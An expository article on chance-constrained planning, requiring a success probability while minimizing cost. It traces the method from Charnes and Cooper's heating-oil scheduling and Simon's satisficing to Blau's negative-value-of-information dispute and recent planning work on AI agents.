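# Requiring a probability of success and minimizing effort or cost: chance-constrained design of plans and agents

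## What it means to fix the probability of success and minimize the cost

In chance-constrained design, the designer defines success, sets the minimum acceptable probability of achieving it, and looks for the lowest-cost plan that reaches that probability. For example, an electricity distributor may need to decide how much supply capacity to put at each point of its network so that demand exceeds supply no more than one time in a thousand. An ambulance service may need to decide where to station its vehicles so that help almost always arrives in time. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) lists these uses along with cloud computing, call centres and portfolio selection. In most of these uses, adding resources always increases reliability a little, and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

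Without such a decision, the natural instruction is to make success as probable as possible, and an agent that follows it has no reason to stop. It can never be certain it has succeeded, so one more precaution always makes success slightly more probable. This is called extreme-seeking, which means pushing a quantity as far as it will go because more of it always scores higher. The problem has led some AI safety researchers to look for goals with a natural end. *Task AGI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes an artificial general intelligence that carries out human orders of limited scope, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. The page suggests that such a system might be easier to build safely than one that pursues long-term goals by itself, partly because it could ask its user questions before and during a task.

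Requiring a probability of success is one way to give an order such a limit. But the order still includes an instruction to minimize cost, and minimizing also pushes toward an extreme. Fixing the probability may therefore only shift that push onto the cost and the way the designer measures success, rather than stop it.

### The formula and its three choices

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. (Where only one decision matters, "plan" will do.) The designer wants the policy π that

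minimizes E[cost | π], subject to P(success | π) ≥ p.

E stands for the average over all random outcomes. The condition after "subject to" is the chance constraint, and p is the required probability. The permitted failure probability is 1 − p. An overview of the field, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), calls it the violation probability.

The designer must choose three parts of the formula: the success event (the condition that counts as having done the task), the cost, and the number p. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated vehicle in a warehouse. The success event is that the vehicle reaches the loading dock without hitting a worker on the way, the cost is the battery charge it uses, and p is a safety threshold.

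Both the success event and the cost tend to be measured proxies for what the designer cares about. Battery charge, for example, stands in for the expense of running the warehouse. The formal definition of success that Pan and colleagues use has no deadline, so a vehicle that reaches the dock at any finite time has succeeded, and a slower trip adds to the cost only if it uses more charge. On one of their simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum, the trained agent lowered its cost by taking longer, smoother trajectories. That is a correct answer to the problem as posed, but it would not suit an operator who needs the task done quickly.

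Raising the required probability of success, p, can sharply increase the minimum cost. Deo and Murthy ask how much capacity an electricity distributor must add to halve the probability of a shortage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. They find that the growth in cost generally depends mainly on how quickly extreme values of each uncertain quantity become rare. For a single supply point with exponentially distributed demand, the capacity needed grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − p), and halving the probability of a shortage takes 10 percent more capacity. If the probability that demand exceeds x falls only as 1/x², halving it takes 41 percent more.

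A designer can also set p higher than any policy can reach. Pan and colleagues handle this by having the agent minimize cost only in situations from which it can reach p. In all other situations, the agent still maximizes the probability of success.

### Four decision rules on one table of plans

Suppose a document must reach a court by Friday. The sender can post it, post it with tracking and a follow-up call, send copies with three carriers, or charter a plane and crew with a second plane on standby. The numbers below are invented.

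| Plan | Cost | Probability of success | 1000 × probability − cost | Reaches 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.90 | 898 | no |
| Careful | 3 | 0.96 | 957 | yes |
| Redundant | 9 | 0.995 | 986 | yes |
| All-out | 500 | 0.9999 | 499.9 | yes |

An agent that maximizes the probability of success charters the planes. This costs 491 more than the redundant plan and raises the probability by about half a percentage point. The agent would switch to a plan that cost 50,000 if that plan raised the probability to 0.99991.

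A priced agent puts a fixed value V on success and maximizes V × (probability of success) − cost. With V = 1000 it picks the redundant plan and doesn't charter the planes, but this depends on V. Above roughly 100,000 it charters the planes too, and between about 17 and 171 it picks the careful plan. Researchers in automated planning usually write the same rule as a penalty for failure, which is equivalent because a reward of V for success and a penalty of V for failure rank the plans identically. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that the link between the size of the penalty and the failure probability of the resulting policy is unclear. With only four plans, the designer can work out this link by hand, and under some conditions, for any given p there is a V that reproduces it. In a large problem, the designer has to search for that V.

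A third rule accepts any plan whose probability of success is at least 0.95. This is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best. The careful, redundant and all-out plans all pass, and the rule gives no way to choose among them. In *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026) criticize an existing planning method, AtLeastProb, for this problem. It stops searching as soon as it finds a plan that meets the threshold, so the plan it returns depends on the order of the search. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes the same problem with a broomstick that must fill a cauldron with 95 percent probability and may still do it by flooding the workshop.

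The success-constrained agent chooses the lowest-cost plan whose probability of success is at least p. With p = 0.95, this is the careful plan, which has a cost of 3. The agent is allowed to use the planes, but doing so would have a higher cost.

The careful plan succeeds with probability 0.96, one percentage point more than the designer required, and an agent that may randomize can give up that point to reduce its average cost. It rolls a die, uses ordinary post on a one and the careful plan otherwise, and succeeds with probability exactly 0.95 at an average cost of 2.83. The constraint is now binding, meaning that the policy meets it with nothing to spare. Optimal policies generally randomize in this way. Otsubo's optimum is a lottery over deterministic policies, and Roche and colleagues prove that a lottery over two is enough in their version, which has whole-number costs and a limited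 budget. Few senders would want their lawyer to choose by rolling a die, and a designer who shares that objection has to rule out randomizing and accept the extra cost of 0.17.

### A cheaper plan that does harm

A fifth plan is to send a motorcycle courier who runs red lights and rides on the pavement. It costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.96. The table does not show the danger to pedestrians, because the cost includes only what the sender pays.

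The success-constrained agent drops the careful plan and hires the courier. The probability maximizer still charters its planes. The priced agent with V = 1000 still sends three copies, because that plan scores 986 and the courier scores 959, but it would hire the courier at any V from about 2 to 228. Under the bare threshold, the courier is one of four equally acceptable plans. Of the four rules at these settings, only the one that avoided waste prefers the harmful plan, and it does both because it minimizes cost.

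The problem is more serious because harmful plans can have low cost for a systematic reason. Precautions that protect bystanders often add to a plan's cost without making success more likely, so they are among the first things a cost minimizer can drop. An agent can do this without any ill will toward pedestrians if it searches a large enough list of plans.

The designer can add the harm to the cost or define success to exclude it, as the warehouse example does with collisions. Under the second approach, a collision counts the same as any other failure, such as a dead battery or a blocked aisle, so with p = 0.95 a policy that hits someone in 5 percent of its runs can still meet the specification. A separate, much stricter constraint on collisions avoids this. All three fixes require the designer to have thought of the harm beforehand.

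### Four questions for any application

Anyone who uses this form, whether for a power grid or an AI agent, needs to check whether effort stops once the probability of success reaches p, where the permitted failures occur, what happens to anything the cost leaves out, and who estimates the probability.

In the table, effort stops once the probability of success reaches p, because the table is small and its numbers are exact. It can also stop there in larger problems. Roche and colleagues tested their planner on a car crossing a grid of roads where tyres often go flat and a flat without a spare ends the trip. Its plans succeeded about as often as required at every setting they tried. They also tried a standard method that combines the required probability with a penalty for failure, and the penalty outweighed the requirement. With a penalty of 50, the car arrived about 94 percent of the time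 even when they required only 15 percent. Agents that learn by trial and error can also overshoot p. Pan and colleagues set p to 0.5, but their simulated robots reached their goals in roughly 78 to 94 percent of runs, because the training steps keep raising the probability of success while lowering the cost. Overshooting is harmless if the extra reliability adds little cost, but in their hopping robot task, setting p to 0.8 or higher sharply increased the cost and barely improved the success rate.

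The number p limits how often runs fail, but not which ones. An ambulance service that must answer 95 percent of calls in time could meet the target by abandoning one remote valley that makes 5 percent of the calls, and minimizing cost favours this if the valley is expensive to serve. Averaging cost over successful and failed runs together can also make failure attractive. In an example by Roche and colleagues, one route always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. Another reaches it with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early at a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10 for failing, the second route costs 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19 on average, so it looks cheaper even though it is riskier and costs more when it succeeds. Requiring a success probability of 0.95 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent that may randomize can still take the second route one time in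 twelve.

Their own remedy is to average the cost over successful runs only, so that failing quickly does not lower the average. They argue that this suits a firefighting drone, because its flight time is useless if it crashes before reaching the fire. It suits a business less well if failed attempts also run up bills, because the objective then leaves those bills out. Otsubo treats both ways of counting, and a designer has to choose between them.

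The estimate of the probability matters more here than under the other rules. If the agent believes that each of the first four plans fails half as often as it really does, the maximizer still picks the all-out plan, because it uses only the ranking of the plans, which has not changed. The priced agent with V = 1000 still picks the redundant one. The success-constrained agent compares its estimates with the required probability, so errors in their level can change its choice. It now estimates that ordinary post has a 0.95 probability of success, accepts it as the cheapest plan that qualifies, and fails twice as often as the designer permitted.

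It is hard to ensure that a plan meets the required probability of success when failures are rare. A plan that fails once in 2,000 runs on average has about a 61 percent chance of showing no failures in 1,000 trials. Deo and Murthy ran the standard sampling method on a transport problem with 1,000 observations, and its plans fell well short of the required probability for targets above 99 percent. Choosing the lowest-cost plan that appears to pass makes this worse, because it favours plans whose failures happened not to appear in the sample.

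Agents that estimate their own probability of success have so far tended to overestimate it, which is the dangerous direction. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every language model tested predicted a higher success rate on 1,140 Python tasks than it went on to achieve. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harder software tasks to three leading models of the time and had a second agent, built on the same model, judge each finished solution. The judges predicted success rates of 73, 77 and 61 percent, but the true rates were 35, 22 and 27 percent. For one model, a statistical correction fitted to the real outcomes almost eliminated the average error, but such a correction only rescales the judgments, which had barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones.

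Training on outcomes does better. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small language-model agent for stating a confidence that matched its actual results on simulated household tasks. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. If a designer permits failure in 5 percent of runs, a gap near 0.12 is still too wide for the designer to tell which plans qualify.

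## Scheduling heating oil: Charnes and Cooper's chance constraints and Simon's satisficing

Chance-constrained planning began in the 1950s with heating oil. A supplier must refine and store the oil before cold weather arrives, but household demand depends on the weather. Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted a better way to schedule production, and Abraham Charnes and William Cooper worked on the problem with G. H. Symonds of the Esso Standard Oil Company. Charnes and Cooper often developed their methods inside companies. Cooper (2002), in *Abraham Charnes and W. W. Cooper (et al.)*, traces their collaboration of more than forty years to a research centre at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and to work with Gulf Oil.

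In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) mention difficulties besides the weather: dividing production among refineries, the other products that refining yields, limited storage, and the need to keep minimum supplies on hand.

### A policy that holds almost always

Their first model was a game against nature, in which the planner picks the schedule that does best against the worst weather the model permits. They limited what nature could do, but the solution still assumed an opponent that knew the company's schedule and chose the most damaging winter. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) later objected in a survey, *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, that such "clairvoyant malevolence" describes weather poorly.

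A second problem was the company's policy of meeting all demand, which it held as the major supplier of a product of national importance. The researchers could describe winters in which it would not have enough oil, whatever it did. They then found that it had run short several times, and that only extraordinary measures outside its control had eased those crises. The policy was impossible to follow literally, but it held almost always in practice, and the chance constraint was a way to write that down.

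In the resulting model, demand is random with a known probability distribution. Success means that supply covers demand, which must happen with at least a set probability. Subject to that requirement, the planner minimizes an average, such as the expected cost of making and storing the oil. If other people bear part of the cost of the extraordinary measures, the company's costs don't include that part, and only the required probability protects those people.

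Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, generalized the method to other problems of planning over time. In their version, the planner first finds the best probability distributions for the decisions, then looks for usable rules, of a form chosen in advance, that come as close as possible to those distributions.

### From a probability to an amount of stock

A chance constraint is awkward to compute with because it contains a random quantity. For some distributions, the planner can replace it with an ordinary inequality, its deterministic equivalent. The simplest case is a single winter with normally distributed demand D, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The company must choose a stock s such that

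P(D ≤ s) ≥ p.

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns D into a standard normal variable, so the probability on the left equals Φ((s − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) = p. Since Φ always increases, the constraint holds exactly when (s − μ)/σ ≥ z, or

s ≥ μ + zσ.

Nothing random remains. The planner stocks the average demand plus a buffer of z standard deviations, and because every extra unit costs money, the cheapest plan holds exactly that amount. For a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 100, the results are:

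| Required probability | z | Stock needed | Extra stock for the next 0.01 percentage points | Implied value of avoiding one unit of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 1164 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 1233 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 3.090 | 1309 | 3.1 | 1000 |

Raising the probability from 0.95 to 0.99 takes nearly 70 more units, or about 17 for each percentage point. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 76 more, or about 85 for each percentage point. No finite stock brings the probability to 1, because a normal distribution has no maximum.

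The increases in stock are less dramatic when compared with how many times rarer shortages become. Cutting shortages from 1 in 10 winters to 1 in 100 takes 105 more units, going to 1 in 1,000 takes another 76, and going to 1 in 10,000 takes another 63. Halving the probability of a shortage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 adds only about 1.5 percent to the stock, compared with the 10 and 41 percent that Deo and Murthy found for demands with more frequent extremes. If demand really is normally distributed, a planner can therefore require a high p without much extra stock.

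The last column of the table helps check whether p is sensible. Suppose one more unit of stock costs 1 and is worthless after the winter. It prevents one unit of shortage with probability 1 − p, so buying it makes sense only if avoiding a unit of shortage is worth at least 1/(1 − p). A company that insists on 0.999 is acting as if each missing unit did a thousand times as much damage as a stored unit costs. More generally, *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems* proves that many problems of minimizing an expected loss have an equivalent problem with chance constraints.

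Choosing the right buffer also requires knowing σ. If the true standard deviation is 120 and the planner believes it is 100, a stock of 1164 runs out in 8.5 percent of winters instead of the intended 5 percent. A stock of 1309 runs out in 0.5 percent, which is five times the intended rate. The same error in σ therefore multiplies the failure rate by more when the required probability of success is higher.

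A similar method works for other distributions. Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, derives the equivalent for constraints with several random quantities, again as a mean plus a multiple of a standard deviation. If the planner knows the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, Hillier suggests a multiple from Chebyshev's inequality, √(p/(1 − p)), which is large enough for any shape. In the oil example, this raises the stock from 1164 to 1436 at p = 0.95, and from 1309 to 4161 at p = 0.999. Hillier warns that this multiple will usually overestimate the need greatly, since it guards against the worst possible distribution. The game against nature applied the same worst-case planning to the weather.

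### Rules that respond to the weather

A company scheduling a whole winter in October can choose a decision rule, which gives each month's production as a function of what the company has observed so far. Charnes and colleagues distinguish several classes of rule. Zero-order rules ignore observations and fix all quantities in advance. Linear rules adjust production in proportion to observed demand. "Clairvoyant" rules use future demands, so no company could follow them, but they show the value of better information and give an upper bound on how well any real rule can perform.

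An invented example shows what a responsive rule can save. Demand in November and demand in December are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 1000 and standard deviation 100. Customers the company cannot serve in November wait until December. Supply must be sufficient with probability 0.95 in each month (a single probability covering both months is harder to handle).

If the company fixes both quantities in October, it refines 1164 units for November. Demand over the two months has mean 2000 and standard deviation 141, so the company needs 2233 units in all by the end of December and must refine another 1068. If it instead waits and sets December's production equal to November's demand, it starts December with 1164 units, however cold November was, and meets the same requirement with an average December production of 1000. Observing November's demand saves 68 units on average,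 though critics later constructed cases in which a chance-constrained planner does better by not observing.

The fixed plan's risk of a shortage also depends on November's demand. The chance of running short in December is 9 percent after a November with demand of 1100, but less than 1 in 2,000 after a November with demand of 900. The plan meets the requirement only on average over all Novembers. Charnes and Kirby (1965) distinguish this "total" constraint from a "conditional" one in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*. A conditional constraint must hold with a set probability given whatever the planner has observed. The responsive rule satisfies both kinds, because its chance of a December shortage is 5 percent after every November.

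But under a total constraint, the responsive rule isn't the cheapest. The company can refine nothing in December after the coldest 1.5 percent of Novembers, and 16 units more than November's demand after all the others. The overall probability of a December shortage is still 5 percent, and average production falls from 1000 to 997. The saving is tiny, but a planner who only minimizes cost will take it and leave customers short just after an exceptionally cold month. A conditional constraint rules this out, but Charnes and Kirby point out that after some observations there may be no decision that reaches the required probability. A refinery with limited capacity could easily be in that position after a very cold November.

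Demand for gas also depends on the weather, and *Supply, Storage, and Service Reliability Decisions by Gas Distribution Utilities* studies how utilities trade off purchases, storage and reliability. Besides adding storage, a utility can sell interruptible service, so that when gas runs short it cuts off customers who agreed to this beforehand.

### Three things to optimize

The chance constraint specifies what the plan must achieve, but not what the planner should optimize. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, consider three objectives. The E model maximizes or minimizes an expected value, such as average profit or average cost. The V model minimizes variance. The P model maximizes the probability of reaching a target. They show that, for a general class of linear decision rules and under certain conditions, all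 three models have deterministic equivalents that are convex programs. In a convex program, any solution that is best among its neighbours is also best overall.

The three can disagree even when there are few plans to choose from. Suppose that a refiner has three plans, all of which satisfy the supply constraint, with normally distributed profits (the numbers are again invented):

| Plan | Average profit | Standard deviation | Probability of at least 75 | Probability of at least 130 |
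|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| C | 80 | 5 | 0.84 | almost 0 |

The E model picks plan A, the V model picks plan C, and the P model, with a target of 75, picks plan B. Charnes and Kirby defend choices like the P model's by arguing that the plan with the highest expected profit may have only a small chance of earning that much, and that people and firms often prefer a gamble with a lower average and a better chance of success. But whether the P model favors a safer plan depends on the target. If the refiner raises the target to 130, the model switches to plan A, the most volatile of the three, because the safer plans almost never reach that target.

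The heating oil model was an E model because it fixed the probability of meeting demand and optimized an average. The success-constrained agent has the same form. The P model is closer to an agent that maximizes its probability of success, and it is the one Charnes and Cooper connected to Herbert Simon's work.

### Simon's satisficing

Simon and Cooper both worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Economists usually described a rational chooser as someone who knows the options and their consequences, can rank all the outcomes, and works out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do, or even could, perform these computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed simpler procedures that a chooser with limited knowledge and computing ability could carry out.

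The first simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided by an aspiration level. The chooser then examines options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon thought that chess players do something similar when they look for a move that leads to a clearly won position. He tried the method on two positions from the middle of a game. The next sixteen moves could go in about 10²⁴ ways, and he needed to examine fewer than 100.

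One objection to satisficing is that someone selling a house may find any price above $15,000 satisfactory, but would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that the seller often has to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next, and so never gets to choose between the two prices. A rational seller could still calculate the best acceptance price for each day, which is the price the seller can expect after rejecting that day's offers and choosing optimally from then on. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must sell by the third day. The last offer will be worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. A seller who rejects the first offer can therefore expect $16,250 on average, which is the acceptance price for the first day.

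This calculation requires knowing the distribution of all future offers. Simon suggested that a seller who doesn't know it will start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in. In his account, aspirations in general rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also keep looking for new options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with a probability they could not compute. Many refused to stay within the options he had allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

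Simon followed this paper with another in 1956. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), he named search and satisficing as the theory's two central concepts.

### What the P model and the chance constraint keep of it

The P model keeps the aspiration level as its target. The firm is satisfied whenever it reaches the target, and exceeding it adds nothing to the model's objective. Charnes and Kirby note that P models therefore tend to have many optimal rules, some of which produce larger profits than others with the same probability of reaching the target.

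The P model drops the satisficer's rule of stopping at a plan that is good enough. A satisficer content with a 0.89 chance of reaching the target accepts plan B, while a planner using the P model must keep looking in case another plan offers 0.90. This planner maximizes the probability of reaching the profit target rather than profit itself. In the refiner's case this is fairly harmless, because every precaution costs money and so makes the profit target harder to reach. But if the target were only that a document reach a court by Friday, with no mention of expense, the planner would charter planes to raise the probability of meeting it.

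A chance constraint sets an aspiration level for the probability. Once that probability reaches 0.95, the oil company's planner has no reason to pay for more reliability. To that extent, a chance constraint is closer to Simon's satisficing than the P model is. But the planner then minimizes cost instead of setting an aspiration level for it.

Simon's paper contains a way to avoid this second optimization too. He allowed a payoff to have several parts, each with its own aspiration level, and counted an option as satisfactory if it reached all of them. He also pointed out that in linear programming, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear limits, it is enough to add the required payoff as another limit and look for any plan that meets them all. For the oil company, this could mean requiring a probability of at least 0.95 and a stock of at most 1250. Any stock between 1164 and 1250 would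 do, and the planner would not have to find the smallest, though a stock above 1164 would waste some oil.

Simon's rule for uncertain outcomes is stricter than a chance constraint because it requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. If demand is normally distributed, no stock of oil can satisfy this rule. Charnes and Cooper's chance constraint can be satisfied, but it requires a probability distribution, which Simon believed people usually lack.

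In both the P model and the chance constraint, the designer fixes the target or the required probability beforehand, so aspirations don't adapt. This is probably an advantage for a public service. If a supplier lowered its required probability whenever meeting it became expensive, customers would lose their protection in the hardest winters. Raising the standard after every easy success weakens the stopping rule, because the chooser soon starts searching again. Simon allowed that, in the long run, choice with adapting aspirations might be equivalent to optimal choice if the effort of searching is taken into account.

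Simon's remaining concern was computation. Finding the best decision rule under chance constraints is hard, and in 1972 Charnes and colleagues reported that they had no algorithm for it in the general two-stage problem, where the planner decides once, observes, and decides again. Requiring a chooser to find that rule seems like the sort of demand Simon had rejected, though in his lecture he described two ways to satisfice: find the optimum for a simplified world, or find a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He thought neither was better in general. He had used the first himself, in joint work on scheduling production when demand fluctuates. He and his co-authors assumed that all costs were quadratic, so that only the expected values of future sales mattered. For heating oil, assuming normal demand similarly reduces a whole distribution to a mean and a standard deviation. Charnes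 and Cooper were satisficing too in this broader sense, since their stock of 1164 is optimal for the simplified world and may be good enough for the real one.

Later researchers carried the P model into data envelopment analysis, a method for comparing organizations such as hospitals by how much output they get from their inputs. The ordinary version compares each hospital with the best performers and classifies it as efficient or inefficient. When inputs and outputs are random, the analyst can use the probability that a hospital reaches a chosen level of performance and add a third category, satisficing. For example, a hospital might qualify by reaching 90 percent of the best performers' level with a probability of at least 0.8. It would still qualify if another hospital reached that level more reliably, so the category restores some of Simon's idea of stopping at a good-enough option, which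 the P model had dropped. Cooper, Deng and colleagues (2002), in *Chance constrained programming approaches to technical efficiencies and inefficiencies*, built related models of technical efficiency, which can be assessed without knowing costs or prices.

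## Blau's example: a planner who does better by not finding out

The heating oil company saved 68 units on average by waiting to see November's demand before it set December's production. Economists measure this benefit with the expected value of perfect information, how much better a planner can expect to do by learning the uncertain quantities before deciding. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes it as an upper limit on what a survey or other investigation could be worth. The expected value of sample information is the same measure for evidence that leaves some doubt, such as a weather forecast. Both measures can be negative for a planner under a chance constraint.

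### Why free information normally can't hurt

Suppose that a planner chooses an action a, the result also depends on an unknown state θ, and u(a, θ) measures how good the result is. Without information, the planner can expect

max over a of E[u(a, θ)].

A planner who first receives a message m can choose a different action after each message, and can expect

E over m of { max over a of E[u(a, θ) | m] }.

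The second amount is never smaller than the first, because the planner can ignore the message and get the first amount by doing what it would have done without it. It chooses a different action only when the message makes that action look better. Perfect information is also worth at least as much as any forecast, because a planner who knows the state could simulate the forecast and act on it.

The argument assumes that the information is free and that nobody else reacts to the planner's having it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) credits David Blackwell with the classic proof for a decision maker who faces only nature, and gives examples of games with several players in which one does worse by knowing more. An oil company doesn't affect the weather by buying a forecast, so other players' reactions can't explain why a planner would do worse by learning about the weather.

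### A planner who would pay not to know

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example where a planner using the basic chance-constrained model assigns a negative value to sample information and an even lower value to perfect information. The same effect occurs in a smaller example with invented numbers.

Demand is low with probability 0.95 and high with probability 0.05. A small supply costs 1 and covers only low demand, while a large supply costs 10 and covers either level. The planner must meet demand with probability at least 0.95, so a planner who knows nothing more buys the small supply.

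Suppose the planner learns the demand before buying and must then meet the same requirement given what it knows. If demand is low, the small supply is still enough. If demand is high, the small supply is certain to fail, so the planner must buy the large one. The expected cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, so the information is worth 1 − 1.45 = −0.45, and the planner would pay up to 0.45 to avoid learning the demand.

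Forecasts can have the same effect. If a warning raises the probability of high demand above 0.05, the small supply no longer meets the requirement and the planner has to pay 10.

| What the planner learns before buying | Probability of a warning | Expected cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 1 | none |
| A forecast that catches half the cases of high demand, with no false alarms | 0.025 | 1.225 | −0.225 |
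| The demand itself | 0.05 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| A forecast that catches every case of high demand, with one false alarm for each | 0.10 | 1.90 | −0.90 |

The first forecast and the perfect information reproduce Blau's ordering, but the ordering doesn't always hold. The second forecast is worse than perfect information because its false alarms make the planner buy the large supply twice as often as necessary.

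Part of the explanation is that perfect information makes the requirement stricter. Once the planner knows the demand, each supply succeeds with probability 0 or 1, so the planner can meet a requirement of 0.95 only by choosing a supply that is certain to succeed. If the planner can randomize, it could buy the right supply 95 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, but the expected cost falls only to 1.38, which is still more than without the information. The stricter requirement doesn't explain everything, because the second forecast also makes the planner worse off while leaving it quite unsure what demand will be.

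The calculation also leaves out a benefit of learning the demand, which raises the probability of success from 95 to 100 percent. The planner counts only the 0.45 increase in average cost, because a chance constraint gives no credit for reliability beyond p.

### One constraint for all messages, or one for each

In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), Charnes and Cooper disputed that Blau had found a dilemma and blamed his analysis rather than their method. They also complained that he had only sketched his broader claims about Bayesian and classical statistics. The arithmetic in the small example is correct, so any mistake there must be in how the planner sets up the problem after the information arrives.

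The example uses a conditional constraint, which must hold separately after each message. A total constraint requires only that the planner's rule as a whole succeed with probability 0.95. Under the cheapest such rule, the planner buys the small supply when demand is low and nothing when demand is high. This costs 0.95 on average, so the information is now worth 0.05.

Under a total constraint, information can never have a negative value. The uninformed plan is still permitted, since a rule may ignore what the planner observes, and having more rules to choose from can't raise the minimum cost. This argument fails under a conditional constraint, which forbids the uninformed plan after some messages.

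The saving of 0.05 comes entirely from the customers with high demand. The uninformed planner also fails to meet their demand, but it delivers the small supply. The informed planner knows that the small supply cannot count as a success, so it delivers nothing. If a partial delivery is useful, the total constraint has made those customers worse off, even though the probability of success is still 0.95. The cost minimizers in later sections also tend to abandon the expensive cases.

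The decision is also hard to justify to a customer. The planner knows that demand is high and could meet it for 10, but refuses because its rule would have succeeded if demand had been low. This reasoning conflicts with what decision theorists call consequentialism, the view that what might have happened but didn't should have no bearing on what to do now. The conditional constraint is consistent with consequentialism, but it gives the planner a reason to avoid information. Information does no harm under the total constraint, provided the planner will follow the original rule even after hearing bad news.

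Chance-constrained programmers knew about this choice before Blau wrote. Eisner, Kaplan and Soden (1971), in *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming*, examined several interpretations of the probability in a constraint that covers more than one period, and asked how earlier decisions and observations should affect later requirements. Charnes and Kirby had allowed the required probability to depend on what the planner has observed. In the supply example, a designer could require certainty after low demand and a probability of 0.5 after high demand. A planner who may randomize then pays 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.20 on average and succeeds with probability 0.975. This avoids abandoning the hard cases completely, but the designer has to decide how much service each of them deserves, a judgment that a single p seemed to make unnecessary.

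### Can a utility function replace the constraint?

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) then started a broader dispute in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, comparing chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse. In a recourse model, the planner can correct a shortfall later, and the model includes the expected cost of the correction. Hogan and his coauthors distinguished mathematical equivalence between the two kinds of model from economic equivalence, and argued that moving from recourse to chance constraints loses much of the practical usefulness. They called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied it with the necessary care.

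In the heating oil example, requiring a 0.95 probability of meeting demand gave the same stock as counting damage of 20 for each missing unit, with storage at 1 a unit. If the cost of storage rises to 2 a unit, the planner who counts the damage reduces the probability of meeting demand to 0.90, while the planner with the fixed requirement stays at 0.95. The two problems give different answers when circumstances change, so a planner can't treat them as equivalent when working out what storage or a forecast is worth.

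Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* that their critics had contrived a very simple example to condemn the whole method, and had then analysed the example wrongly. They said they were showing this "once again".

Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, tried to give information a sensible value within the theory. In his models, the planner doesn't know the exact distribution of demand but can observe a sample from it first. He used Bayesian methods to derive the value of the sample for recourse models. He then assumed a utility function and derived similar results for chance-constrained models.

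Irving LaValle's *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) compared the optimal values of chance-constrained programs under different assumptions about what the planner learns. He objected to Jagannathan's approach in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987), arguing that introducing a utility function produces a different problem from the one with the chance constraint. Blau's example is therefore not refuted by showing that information doesn't make the planner worse off in the new problem.

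A priced agent and a planner with the conditional constraint can make the same purchases even though their problems are not equivalent. Suppose the priced agent values success at V = 100 in the supply example. Without information, it buys the small supply, which scores 95 − 1 = 94, while the large supply scores 90. If it learns the demand, it buys whichever supply is needed and scores 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 90 = 98.55 on average. The constrained planner makes the same purchases in each case, but it would pay up to 0.45 to avoid the information, while the priced agent would pay up to 4.55 to get it. These valuations differ by 5, which is the value the priced agent places on raising the probability of success from 0.95 to 1. An observer who saw only their purchases would notice this disagreement only if someone offered them a forecast.

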